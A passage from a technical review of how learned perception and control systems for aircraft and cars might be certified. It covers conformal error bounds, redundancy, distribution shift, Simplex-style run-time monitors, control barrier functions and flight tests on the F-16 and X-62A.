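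The following figures apply both rules to the FAA's probability targets, counting each flight hour as one run.

| Failure class | Permitted probability per hour | Minimum calibration hours | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 999,999,999 | 3 billion |

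A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years to complete 3 billion hours. A simulator could produce the runs faster, but the bound would then cover simulated sensing errors.

Setting a separate bound for each moment of a run requires still more data. Suppose a run has 200 steps, and engineers want at most a 1% chance that the error exceeds its bound at any of them. By the union bound, that chance is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. Dividing the 1% equally allows each step a 1 in 20,000 chance of exceeding its bound, which requires 19,999 runs. Scoring each run by its largest error requires only 99 runs for the same 1%, but it gives one limit for the whole run, so a network that is accurate on a straight but poor in one bend gets the bend's limit everywhere.

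### Redundant sensors and filtering

Redundancy could reduce the data needed for each sensor. Suppose two perception systems each exceed their bounds once in 100,000 hours, a rate that 300,000 failure-free hours would support. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the catastrophic target. The aircraft must also have a safe response when the systems disagree, such as abandoning the approach, because two conflicting estimates are not enough to identify the wrong one.

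Independence is hard to verify, as it is for the three subsystems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose for cars. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, both fail together about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate. To meet the target, the shared fraction must be below about 1 in 10,000. Showing this by counting would take about 30,000 failures of one system without a simultaneous failure of the other. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that again means 3 billion hours. Engineers can provoke failures deliberately, for example with fog or a dirty lens, but only from causes they have thought of.

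In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on the same runway images and found no clear correlation in how closely the two networks' boxes matched the true runway. This is mildly encouraging for independence, but both networks found the runway in nearly every image, so we can learn little from the comparison about the rare images on which both might fail.

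Filtering combines successive images, and it needs independence over time. If each image has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n images has a standard deviation of

σ √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging 25 images with independent errors cuts the typical error to a fifth. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, averaging can't cut it below half, however many images are used. A network that misreads a runway marking may repeat the mistake in every image until the view changes, and averaging those images won't remove it.

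### Bounds that vary with the vehicle's state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that perception error often depends more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. Its method is meant to avoid both a single loose limit on this error and a separate limit for every time step.

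One method divides the state space into regions and scores each run by its largest error in each region. Each region has its own bound and permitted miss rate, and the miss rates add up to α. By the union bound, all the regional bounds then hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 5%, seven regions with equal miss rates need at least 139 runs through each region, whereas separate bounds for 90 time steps would need 1,799 runs.

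A genetic algorithm searches for good regions. It starts with 1,000 random divisions of the state space into boxes, keeps the better half, and combines and randomly alters them to make new candidates. It repeats this for 100 generations. The search favours small bounds in places the vehicle visits often or early in a run, because early uncertainty grows at every later step of the reachability calculation. It can also give a region with large errors a larger share of α, which lowers the bound there. Geng and colleagues search on one set of runs and set the bounds on another, so that the regions are not tailored to the runs used to set the bounds.

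Their tool, Verisig, then computes the reachable set under the regional bounds. When this set straddles a border between regions, or allows more than one steering command, the tool must follow each possibility as a separate branch. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so the researchers enclose each group of nearby branches in a single set. The result is still sound but more conservative, because the enclosing set includes states that were in none of the branches.

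The method was tested on two problems, each with 4,000 generated runs and a target of 95% confidence. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from camera images. In the other, a one-tenth-scale racing car turns a corner using lidar, and its perception network feeds a particle filter, which combines successive measurements. The comparison was with an earlier method that sets a bound for each time step and optimises how the steps are weighted, which avoids the union bound.

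| Problem and method | Total size of reachable sets | Closest verified distance to a wall | Computing time | Test runs within the error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.360 | – | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Mountain Car, 2 regions | 9.845 | – | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | – | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours | 97.5% |
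| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 196 hours | 94.6% |

For Mountain Car, using seven regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller than the best time-based result, but the computation took five times as long. Using only two regions gave much worse results than the time-based method. For the racing car, the sets shrank by only 0.5% and the verified distance to the wall grew by about a centimetre. The regional bounds covered more of the test runs than the target required, probably because the union bound is conservative, so it may be possible to tighten them.

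Merging branches saved a lot of time on the racing car. With a limit of 25 branches per step, the calculation took 49 hours and guaranteed only 9 centimetres of clearance. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 20.95 centimetres. Raising the limit to 500 tripled the time without improving the guaranteed clearance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branching occurs.

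Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate poor conditions absent from the network's training. They also blurred the calibration images, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can bound the errors of a degraded network, but it does not test a change in conditions after calibration. The confidence level is also far below aviation's. At 95%, the error may exceed its bounds in one run out of 20. Reaching a miss rate of 1 in 10 million with nine equal regions would require about 90 million runs through each region.

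### Calibrated uncertainty for runway cameras

Several research groups with Airbus staff or funding have worked on statistical bounds for landing cameras. The usual system draws a box around the runway in the image. It then locates the runway's corners inside the box and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation, together called its pose.

Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the box, which must contain the whole runway or the next stage will lose a corner. They used LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of synthetic and real images. Their two networks scored about 97 and 98 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, but only about 1 when the box also had to contain the entire runway. Widening the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the version, raised the stricter scores to between 53 and 57. The widened boxes contained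 the whole runway 74% to 77% of the time, so about a quarter still cut off part of it. The target was 70%, and the boxes exceeded it largely because the method splits the permitted miss rate among the four sides.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that outputs a position and a standard deviation for each runway corner. The standard deviation can be larger for a hazy image than for a clear one. After training on 10,093 LARD images, the network had an average error of 0.8 pixels on 1,261 others. Its standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

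The researchers also adapted a consistency check from satellite navigation. Four corners provide eight measurements, two more than the six unknowns in the pose. The system finds the pose that best fits the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and rejects the image if the mismatch is too large for the stated uncertainties. In one image the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and the check detected the mistake because no pose fitted all four corners. It also clearly separated normal images from those in which the researchers had artificially introduced the same mistake. However, if all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, a wrong pose can fit the corners exactly, and the check cannot detect the fault.

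Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extended this check to calculate a protection level like those of satellite navigation:

protection level = g λ + k σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary pose error, and the permitted risk determines k. The product gλ covers undetected faults, where λ is the largest mismatch a fault could cause before its chance of passing the check falls below a small permitted value, and g is the greatest pose error per unit of mismatch.

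A simulation modelled a camera approaching a runway 50 metres wide, with independent Gaussian errors of 1 pixel and a total permitted risk of 1 in 100,000. At a distance of 2 kilometres, using only the runway's four corners, the protection level was over 700 metres along the runway and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and vertically. These bounds are too loose to guide a landing. When another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation, they fell to below 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. Using more reference points also tightened the bound along the runway, which at 1 kilometre, without the extra sensor, fell from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20.

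The weakest part of the calculation is the fault rate. Satellite engineers have years of fault records, but nobody has comparable data for networks that locate runway corners. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being faulty, independently of the others. With only four corners, their method covers a fault in one corner at a time. At the assumed rate, two corners are faulty together in about 6 images per 100 million, which is negligible. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the figure would be 6 per million, or 60% of the permitted risk. Independence is also doubtful, because the misplaced runway end in the 2025 study made two corners wrong at once. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that the fault rate and the network's calibration must both be established before anyone uses these protection levels in operation.

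The Gaussian assumption matters too. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty estimates to networks that locate points in images without altering the original predictions, so a manufacturer could add them to a network it has already validated. On a general collection of photographs, the errors were best fitted by a Student-t distribution, which allows more very large errors than a Gaussian. A Gaussian error exceeds 4.9 standard deviations once in a million cases. For a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, chosen here for illustration, the once-in-a-million threshold is about 22 standard deviations. Overbounding could allow for this, as it does in satellite navigation, but the protection level would grow accordingly.

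The available images also limit what these results can support. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), studies of vision-based landing typically rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe the operational design domain in detail. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) found that its runway dataset had few images in which the runway appears large, as it does shortly before touchdown. Average coverage on such a dataset is weak evidence about the last seconds of an approach, when the aircraft has the least time to recover.

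### When service differs from calibration

The main objection to statistical bounds is that conditions in service will differ from those during calibration. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman et al., 2026) accepts that the usual guarantees no longer hold when this happens. Researchers have developed several methods for shifted conditions, but each needs some knowledge of the shift.

The simplest method subtracts an allowance from the guaranteed coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the conditions in calibration and those in service. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two sets of conditions. Suppose 1% of flights in service meet weather that never occurred during calibration, and conditions are otherwise the same. A guaranteed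 coverage of 95% falls only to 94%, but a guaranteed miss rate of 1 in 10 million rises to just over 1 in 100, because the bound might fail on every flight in the new weather. The method is therefore adequate for the confidence levels in most research papers but not for those in aviation.

Reweighting can do better when the calibration data include the right conditions in the wrong proportions, but it cannot make up for a condition with no calibration runs. If rain makes up 10% of the calibration runs and 50% of flights in service, engineers can give each rainy run nine times the weight of a dry one. By a standard formula, 1,000 runs weighted this way carry about as much information as 360 unweighted runs. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) notes that engineers typically have to estimate the weights and proposes wider bounds that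 allow for errors in those estimates. In the paper's experiments, the bounds widened as the shift grew and tightened with more data.

Adaptive methods adjust the bound during operation, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a series of successes. They can keep the long-run miss rate near its target even when conditions change. However, the system needs the true state to detect a miss, and it widens the bound only after the error has occurred, which is too late if the first miss puts the aircraft off the runway.

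Rahaman and colleagues instead use a generative model to produce data for the new environment. They then use a robust form of conformal prediction to widen the bounds, allowing for differences between the generated data and reality. The resulting plans remained safe under several kinds of shift in a simulator. The guarantee still requires a limit on how far the generated data can differ from reality, and checking that limit takes real data from the new environment.

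## The case for certifying a run-time monitor instead of the learned controller

Proofs and statistical bounds are both attempts to establish how wrong a learned controller can be, but some aerospace engineers would rather make safety depend less on the answer. They would let an unproved learned controller steer, check it continuously with a run-time monitor, and switch to a simple backup controller before the vehicle leaves its safety envelope. The authority would then certify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, much as the safety case for WAAS relies on a simple monitor instead of a proof about its Kalman filter.

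Traditional verification of an autonomous controller may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*). A monitor's task is much easier than the controller's, because it only has to recognise the last moment at which the backup can still prevent an accident and doesn't have to steer well. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, provided that the architecture keeps this behaviour from affecting safety.

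### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that normally runs the vehicle, a backup controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses which one is in control.

Engineers first work out the set of states from which the backup can always avoid the failure set. The backup's set may be smaller than the full safety envelope, which also includes states that only a better controller could recover from. If the vehicle starts inside the backup's set, and the module always switches before the vehicle can leave it, the vehicle stays safe whatever the complex controller commands. The proof therefore doesn't depend on that controller's size or training.

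The standards body ASTM International has turned this idea into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The 2017 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, covered only unmanned aircraft. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and allows for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM describes run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for such functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing employees, have written about the philosophy behind a revision of the standard.

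According to the scope published by the AI Standards Hub, the components that provide the assurance must still meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment dictates. If wrong steering after touchdown is catastrophic, as Paul and colleagues class it, the monitor, switch and backup would need level A, the most demanding level.

### Detection, switching, recovery and return

The monitor must act early enough to allow for how far the vehicle moves before it is under control again. Suppose the taxiing aircraft points 30 degrees away from the centreline and travels at 5 metres per second, so that it drifts outward at 2.5 metres per second. If the monitor takes 1 second to detect the danger and hand over to the backup, the aircraft drifts 2.5 metres. The backup then steers back at 24 degrees, and the aircraft drifts another 1.5 metres before it is parallel to the line. The total drift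 is 4 metres, so if the failure set starts at 10 metres and sensing is perfect, the monitor must act at 6 metres.

The choice of backup affects this figure. A backup that only brakes, at 2 m/s², needs no estimate of the centreline's position, but the aircraft would roll another 6.25 metres and drift another 3.1 metres sideways before stopping, for a total drift of 5.6 metres. Braking to a stop also can't serve as a backup for an aircraft in flight.

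Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three ways a monitor can intervene. A filtering monitor makes small changes to the learned controller's commands to keep the vehicle within limits. A switching monitor replaces the commands with a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the learned controller. A latched monitor keeps the backup in control longer, until the vehicle meets specified conditions.

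Without those conditions, control could pass back and forth between the learned controller and the backup. If the monitor returned control as soon as the aircraft was 5.9 metres from the line, the learned controller could steer outward again at once. A designer might require the aircraft to be within 2 metres of the line, with its nose nearly parallel to it, for several seconds. If a fault in the learned controller persists, even this rule only delays the next intervention, so the designer may prefer to leave the backup in control for the rest of the journey.

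### The monitor's own sensing error

So far the monitor has known the true position of the aircraft. In practice it also has to work from an estimate, and must assume that the aircraft is farther from the line than the estimate suggests. With a sensing-error bound of ē, it must act when the estimated distance reaches

10 − 4 − ē

If the sensing-error bound is 2 metres, the threshold is 4 metres. An aircraft that appears to be 4 metres from the line could actually be 6 metres from it, and another 4 metres of drift would take it to the edge of the failure set.

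| Error bound | Monitor acts at an estimated | True distance could be as small as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 1 m | 5 m | 4 m |
| 2 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| 3 m | 3 m | 0 m |
| 6 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The last column shows that an error in the other direction causes an unnecessary intervention. At a bound of 3 metres, the monitor could take over from an aircraft that is exactly on the centreline. At 6 metres the threshold is zero, so the learned controller is never allowed to act. If the heading estimate could also be off by 5 degrees, the monitor must allow for an angle of 35 degrees, which increases the drift to 4.9 metres and lowers every threshold by 0.9 metres.

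A monitor removes the need to bound what the learned controller commands, but somebody still has to bound the error of the monitor's sensor. In a car, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) following distance could define the edge of the envelope, and the monitor would have to allow for errors in the measured gap to the vehicle ahead.

The monitor needs its own sensor, which must not fail together with the learned perception. Suppose the perception network mistakes the line at the runway's edge for the centreline. The learned controller steers towards the edge, while the network's estimate shows the aircraft getting closer to the centre. A monitor that used the same estimate would never intervene. Even with a separate sensor, a small share of common-cause failures could undo most of the benefit, as with redundant perception systems.

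Satellite navigation is an obvious choice because glare and painted markings don't affect it, but its protection levels may be too large for a runway. With the horizontal multiplier of 6 used for WAAS approaches, even a standard deviation of 1 metre gives a protection level of 6 metres, at which the learned controller could never act. The designer would need an independent sensor with a much tighter bound, which may be hard to find if the camera was chosen because no such sensor was available.

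### Control barrier functions

A simple threshold gives the learned controller complete freedom until the monitor takes over. A filter can intervene more gradually, and engineers often build one from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as the vehicle approaches the edge:

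dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. A quantity that shrinks no faster than in proportion to its own size never reaches zero, so a vehicle that starts inside the safe set stays there.

To turn this into a rule for commands, let the vehicle's dynamics be dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The rate of change of h then has a part that the vehicle's own motion causes, written L_f h, and a part that depends on the command, L_g h multiplied by u. The condition becomes

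L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −αh(x)

At every moment, the filter finds the command satisfying this inequality that is closest to the learned controller's choice. If that choice already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For example, let p be a vehicle's distance from the line and the command u be its outward speed. With h = 10 − p, the rule is u ≤ α(10 − p). If α is 0.5 per second, the vehicle may move outward at up to 2 metres per second when it is 6 metres from the line, at up to 0.5 metres per second at 9 metres, and not at all at 10 metres. An aircraft cannot choose its sideways speed directly, so its barrier function must also include its heading.

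### Allowing for measurement error

The rule assumes that the filter knows x. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted it for a filter that has only an estimate x̂, with an error of at most ε. Let A, B and C be limits on how much L_f h, αh and L_g h can change per unit of error. The worst case is then that all three differ from their estimated values in the harmful direction, so the filter requires

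L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u − ε(A + B + C‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂)

In the illustration, A and C are zero and B equals α, so the rule becomes u ≤ α(10 − p̂ − ε). A vehicle that appears to be 6 metres from the line, with an error bound of 2 metres, may move outward at no more than 1 metre per second instead of 2. The rule makes the same allowance for error as the threshold calculation but applies it gradually.

The term C‖u‖ is more troublesome because it grows with the size of the command. Suppose each unit of steering appears to raise dh/dt by 0.3, but this effect could change by 0.2 for every metre of error. If ε is 1 metre, a unit of steering still raises dh/dt by at least 0.1. If ε is 2 metres, it could lower dh/dt by 0.1, so steering harder only weakens the guarantee. This can happen when a car is heading straight for an obstacle that may be slightly to the left or right, since steering either way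 could be a mistake.

A command that satisfies the rule is certain to exist only if, at every possible estimate, ε is smaller than the larger of

‖L_g h(x̂)‖ / C  and  (L_f h(x̂) + αh(x̂)) / (A + B)

If ε is below the first limit, a strong enough command can restore safety despite the uncertainty, and if it is below the second, the vehicle is safe without any command. If ε exceeds both, the filter can't guarantee that any command will keep the vehicle safe, and the monitor can't verify that the vehicle is safe even if it is.

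Dean and colleagues use these limits to decide how much training data the perception system needs. Their model of its error counts nearby examples:

error at x ≤ Lr + σ/√n

where n is the number of training images from states within a distance r of x, L limits how much the error can grow over that distance, and σ represents noise in the training data. If Lr is 0.1 metres and σ is 1 metre, a place where the filter can tolerate 0.2 metres of error needs more than 100 nearby images. A tolerance of 0.15 metres needs more than 400, and at 0.1 metres no number is enough unless the designer reduces r. Designers should therefore collect more images where the filter has little tolerance for error, instead of sampling evenly.

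The formula is a model, and Dean and colleagues connect it to a high-probability bound only for a particular class of regression methods. It may not hold for a neural network's errors.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it under the measurement-robust version. The outcome was the same in a more realistic test, in which a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and pitch from a fixed camera.

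This supports the method but is not a guarantee. The filter was designed for errors of at most 0.2, but the largest error in the camera run was 0.201. The researchers estimated the three slope limits from a grid of sample points, which could miss a steeper slope between points. They also note that in practice engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter break the rule at a penalty when no command satisfies it. The filter then always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

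### Robust and adaptive filters

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a filter that doesn't need an error bound to choose its commands. It replaces the terms in ε with a fixed allowance:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x̂)‖²

They treat a sensing error as if it were an error in the command, since the controller issues the command that would suit x̂ instead of x. If the command changes by at most K per unit of state, an error of size δ alters it by at most Kδ. The allowance covers this completely when Kδ ≤ γ₁. For larger errors the vehicle may leave the safe set, but h cannot fall below

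−(Kδ − γ₁)² / (4αγ₂)

With α, γ₁ and γ₂ all equal to 1 and K equal to 5, the system stays in the safe set despite errors of up to 0.2 metres. An error of 0.4 metres could let h fall to −0.25, which is 0.25 metres outside the boundary if h is a distance in metres. That is acceptable only if the designer set the boundary at least that far inside the true limit.

If commands are unlimited, such a filter exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, whereas the measurement-robust version may not. Real vehicles have limited steering and brakes, so this advantage is partly theoretical. The filter also helps less with certification than with design, because the engineer still needs δ to calculate how far the vehicle could stray.

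Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't solve the problem either. They can make the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which raises K and may reduce the error the controller can tolerate. In a simulation by Nanayakkara and colleagues, a robot had to follow a winding path that lay partly outside a permitted corridor, while its estimates made it appear safer than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed at an error level of 0.1. With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot was safe at that level but stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path.

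In another simulation, which started slightly outside the safe set, large errors made the vehicle diverge under the measurement-robust filter but not under the new one. This divergence doesn't violate the measurement-robust guarantee, which doesn't cover that starting point, but the comparison does show an extra capability of the new filter.

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust γ₁ and γ₂ while the vehicle is moving. Their software samples possible true states around the current estimate, checks how much the command would vary among them, and picks the values that minimise how far the vehicle could stray from the safe set. The allowance is then large near an obstacle and close to zero in open space. This method also needs an error bound, which in their experiments came from the 95% confidence interval that the robot's own position estimator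 calculated.

They tested four versions on a tracked robot, which used a camera and inertial sensors to drive around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The deviation period is the number of seconds the filter kept the robot away from its desired path.

| Allowance for sensing error | Deviation period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Fell off the platform after 24 seconds |
| Fixed | 35.8 s | Safe |
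| Varies with h only | 26.3 s | Violated the safety limit |
| Adapted to the current uncertainty | 16.6 s | Safe |

The version that varied only with h had been safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant. On the real robot the uncertainty changed over time, but the allowance did not change with it. The adaptive version was safe and less conservative than the fixed one. But a 95% interval falls far short of aviation's targets, and if the estimator understates the uncertainty, the filter's allowance will be too small.

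Later work also depends on error bounds. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes a known bound. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) bring the method closer to Simplex by predicting where a previously certified backup would take the vehicle. They account for limits on commands and for uncertainty about the vehicle's own dynamics, with error bounds on the estimated parameters.

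### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The strongest evidence that an envelope monitor can work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. According to DefenceTalk, the Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which F-16s flew into the ground while under control, with 24 deaths.

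*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes a system that uses a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity to predict a collision. If one is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. The U.S. Air Force requires the system to prevent collisions but to activate only when necessary, so the recovery begins at the last instant. The recovery has to begin earlier when the aircraft's position is more uncertain.

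Fighter Sweep describes a student who failed to respond while his aircraft dived at 55 degrees. His instructor was calling for him to recover for the third time when Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft was losing roughly 1,000 feet per second, so a height error of 100 feet would have delayed the recovery by only a tenth of a second.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of ground-collision accidents. Checking that figure would require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the number of saves.

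Auto GCAS has several advantages that a monitor for a learned controller may lack. The terrain it must avoid is fixed and mapped, and one recovery manoeuvre works in most situations. The system's sensing is also independent of the failure it guards against, because a pilot's loss of consciousness doesn't affect the satellite signals or the terrain map. Fog, by contrast, could affect both a learned controller's camera and a monitor that relies on another camera.

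### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has flown learned controllers behind a monitor of this kind in the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. According to the trade publication The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the learned controllers. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the controllers "completely unproven" but rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

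The aircraft made 12 such test flights in December 2022, and Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours under AI control. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported no major issues but some differences from simulation. In September 2023 a learned controller flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

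The flights had other protections besides the monitor. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the controllers' earlier simulations had no rules against exceeding the F-16's structural limits, and that the team added such rules shortly before live flights. A controller could fly live only after it had routinely flown safely in training and testing, which the Department of Defense described as coming ["in advance of formal verification methods"](DefenseScoop (2024)).

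Little has been published about interventions. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but doesn't count the separate automatic safety trips. In tests in April 2026, a learned controller used live infrared data to steer towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* adds that a parallel programme tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within operating limits, but it also gives no intervention figures.

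These flights show that a test team can put an unproved controller in a fighter without unusual risk, which was their main purpose according to Defense One (2024). But 17 hours without an accident are too few to show that accidents are rare enough for certification. By the usual rule for trials without a failure, they give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one accident per 6 hours. That bound also assumes a fixed design, but the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

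A flight without interventions does not test the monitor. Engineers have to provoke dangerous commands and sensor errors deliberately and record how much safety margin remains after each recovery. The X-62A also relies on a trained pilot as its last protection, and a driverless car or pilotless aircraft would need an automatic backup instead. Limits on an aircraft's own speed, attitude and acceleration cannot reveal that its infrared sensor has reported the wrong position for another aircraft.

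## The case that camera and lidar errors cannot be bounded in advance

Worst-case proofs, statistical bounds and run-time monitors all need a limit on some sensor's error. Sceptics argue that nobody can supply that limit for a camera or a lidar, because a bound must state which inputs it covers. This is easy for a distance, such as "0 to 10 metres", but nobody knows how to do it for images, so nobody can tell whether the next image falls under the certificate.

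Some of the researchers who develop proofs say this themselves. Katz and colleagues used an image generator for the taxiing task because the alternative was to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write that the boundary between where learned perception works and where it fails "is poorly characterized". They list both images and lidar returns among the signals that depend on lighting, fog and rain. Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia, in a poster for *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, write that "Currently we can't design provably correct perception modules". None of them gives up on safety arguments, and their alternative methods are a good test of the sceptical view.

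The view that camera and lidar errors cannot be bounded in advance combines three claims, and answering one may not answer the others. The first is that engineers cannot specify the set of inputs. The second is that the largest error, even if known, would be too large to be useful. For instance, when a network overlooks an object, its distance estimate is in effect infinite. The third is that conditions change after approval, as markings wear, airports repaint them and lenses get scratched.

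### Why average accuracy is not enough

Engineers can measure a network's average error without specifying every input, but a feedback loop can fail even when the average is tiny. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, show this with a one-dimensional system that drifts away from its target unless the controller keeps correcting it. The following numbers illustrate their argument. Let x be the system's position in metres, x̂ the network's estimate and r the position it should move to:

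x ← 2x − 2x̂ + r

With a perfect estimate, the system reaches r in one step. Suppose engineers have checked the network from −5 to 5 metres, and it is exact everywhere except in a strip 1 centimetre wide around 3 metres, where it outputs 0. Its average error is 3 millimetres, and a test at 1,000 random positions in this range would have a 37% chance of missing the strip. If an operator sends the system to 3 metres and then commands it to return to 0, the system moves to 6 metres, outside the checked range. If the network still outputs 0 there, the system continues to 12 and then 24 metres.

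The taxiing aircraft tolerates sensing errors better, because one wrong image moves it only slightly and the next correct image brings it back. But a guarantee for any control loop of this kind requires an error bound at every point.

Dean and Recht prove such a bound for a simple learned perception method that estimates position by averaging the recorded positions of similar training images. They collect the images by driving the system to points spread evenly over a region, while a simpler but noisy sensor records its position. As in the error model for measurement-robust filters, the error at any point depends on how far away the nearby training images are, and also on how many there are to average out the noise. With enough data, the error stays below a stated limit throughout the sampled region with high probability, and the control loop performs almost as well as with perfect sensing.

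The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does with the method of Dean, Matni and colleagues. Ten samples along each axis make 1,000 samples in three dimensions and a million in the six dimensions needed to describe a camera's position and orientation. Halving the spacing multiplies these totals by 8 and 64. Collecting a million images at one per second takes about 12 days, which is feasible, and Dean and Recht point out that many problems in robotics have few dimensions.

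However, they also assume, as that method does, that each camera pose corresponds to exactly one image, whatever the weather and light. If the height of the sun, the density of fog and the wetness of the ground each needed its own axis, the million images would become a billion, or 32 years of recording. Engineers would also have to know that no other axes were missing. The result therefore supports the sceptics if engineers know only that the images change smoothly. Knowledge of how a scene produces an image could reduce the amount of data needed.

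### What pixel-wise bounds leave out

Most proofs about image networks use the set of images that differ from a recorded image by at most δ at each pixel, rather than a set of realistic images. The per-pixel set is easy to define, but it bears little relation to the changes that occur in front of a camera.

A small image might show the centreline as a column of 8 white pixels (value 1) on black tarmac (value 0). If the aircraft moves sideways until the line falls on the next column, 16 pixels change by 1. A pixel-wise bound that covers this harmless shift needs δ = 1, which allows every possible image, including a blank one. Bounding the Euclidean distance between images instead does not help much. The shifted image is √16 = 4 from the original, while an image with the line erased is only √8, or about 2.8, from it. Any bound loose enough to include the shift therefore also includes an image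 in which no network could find the line.

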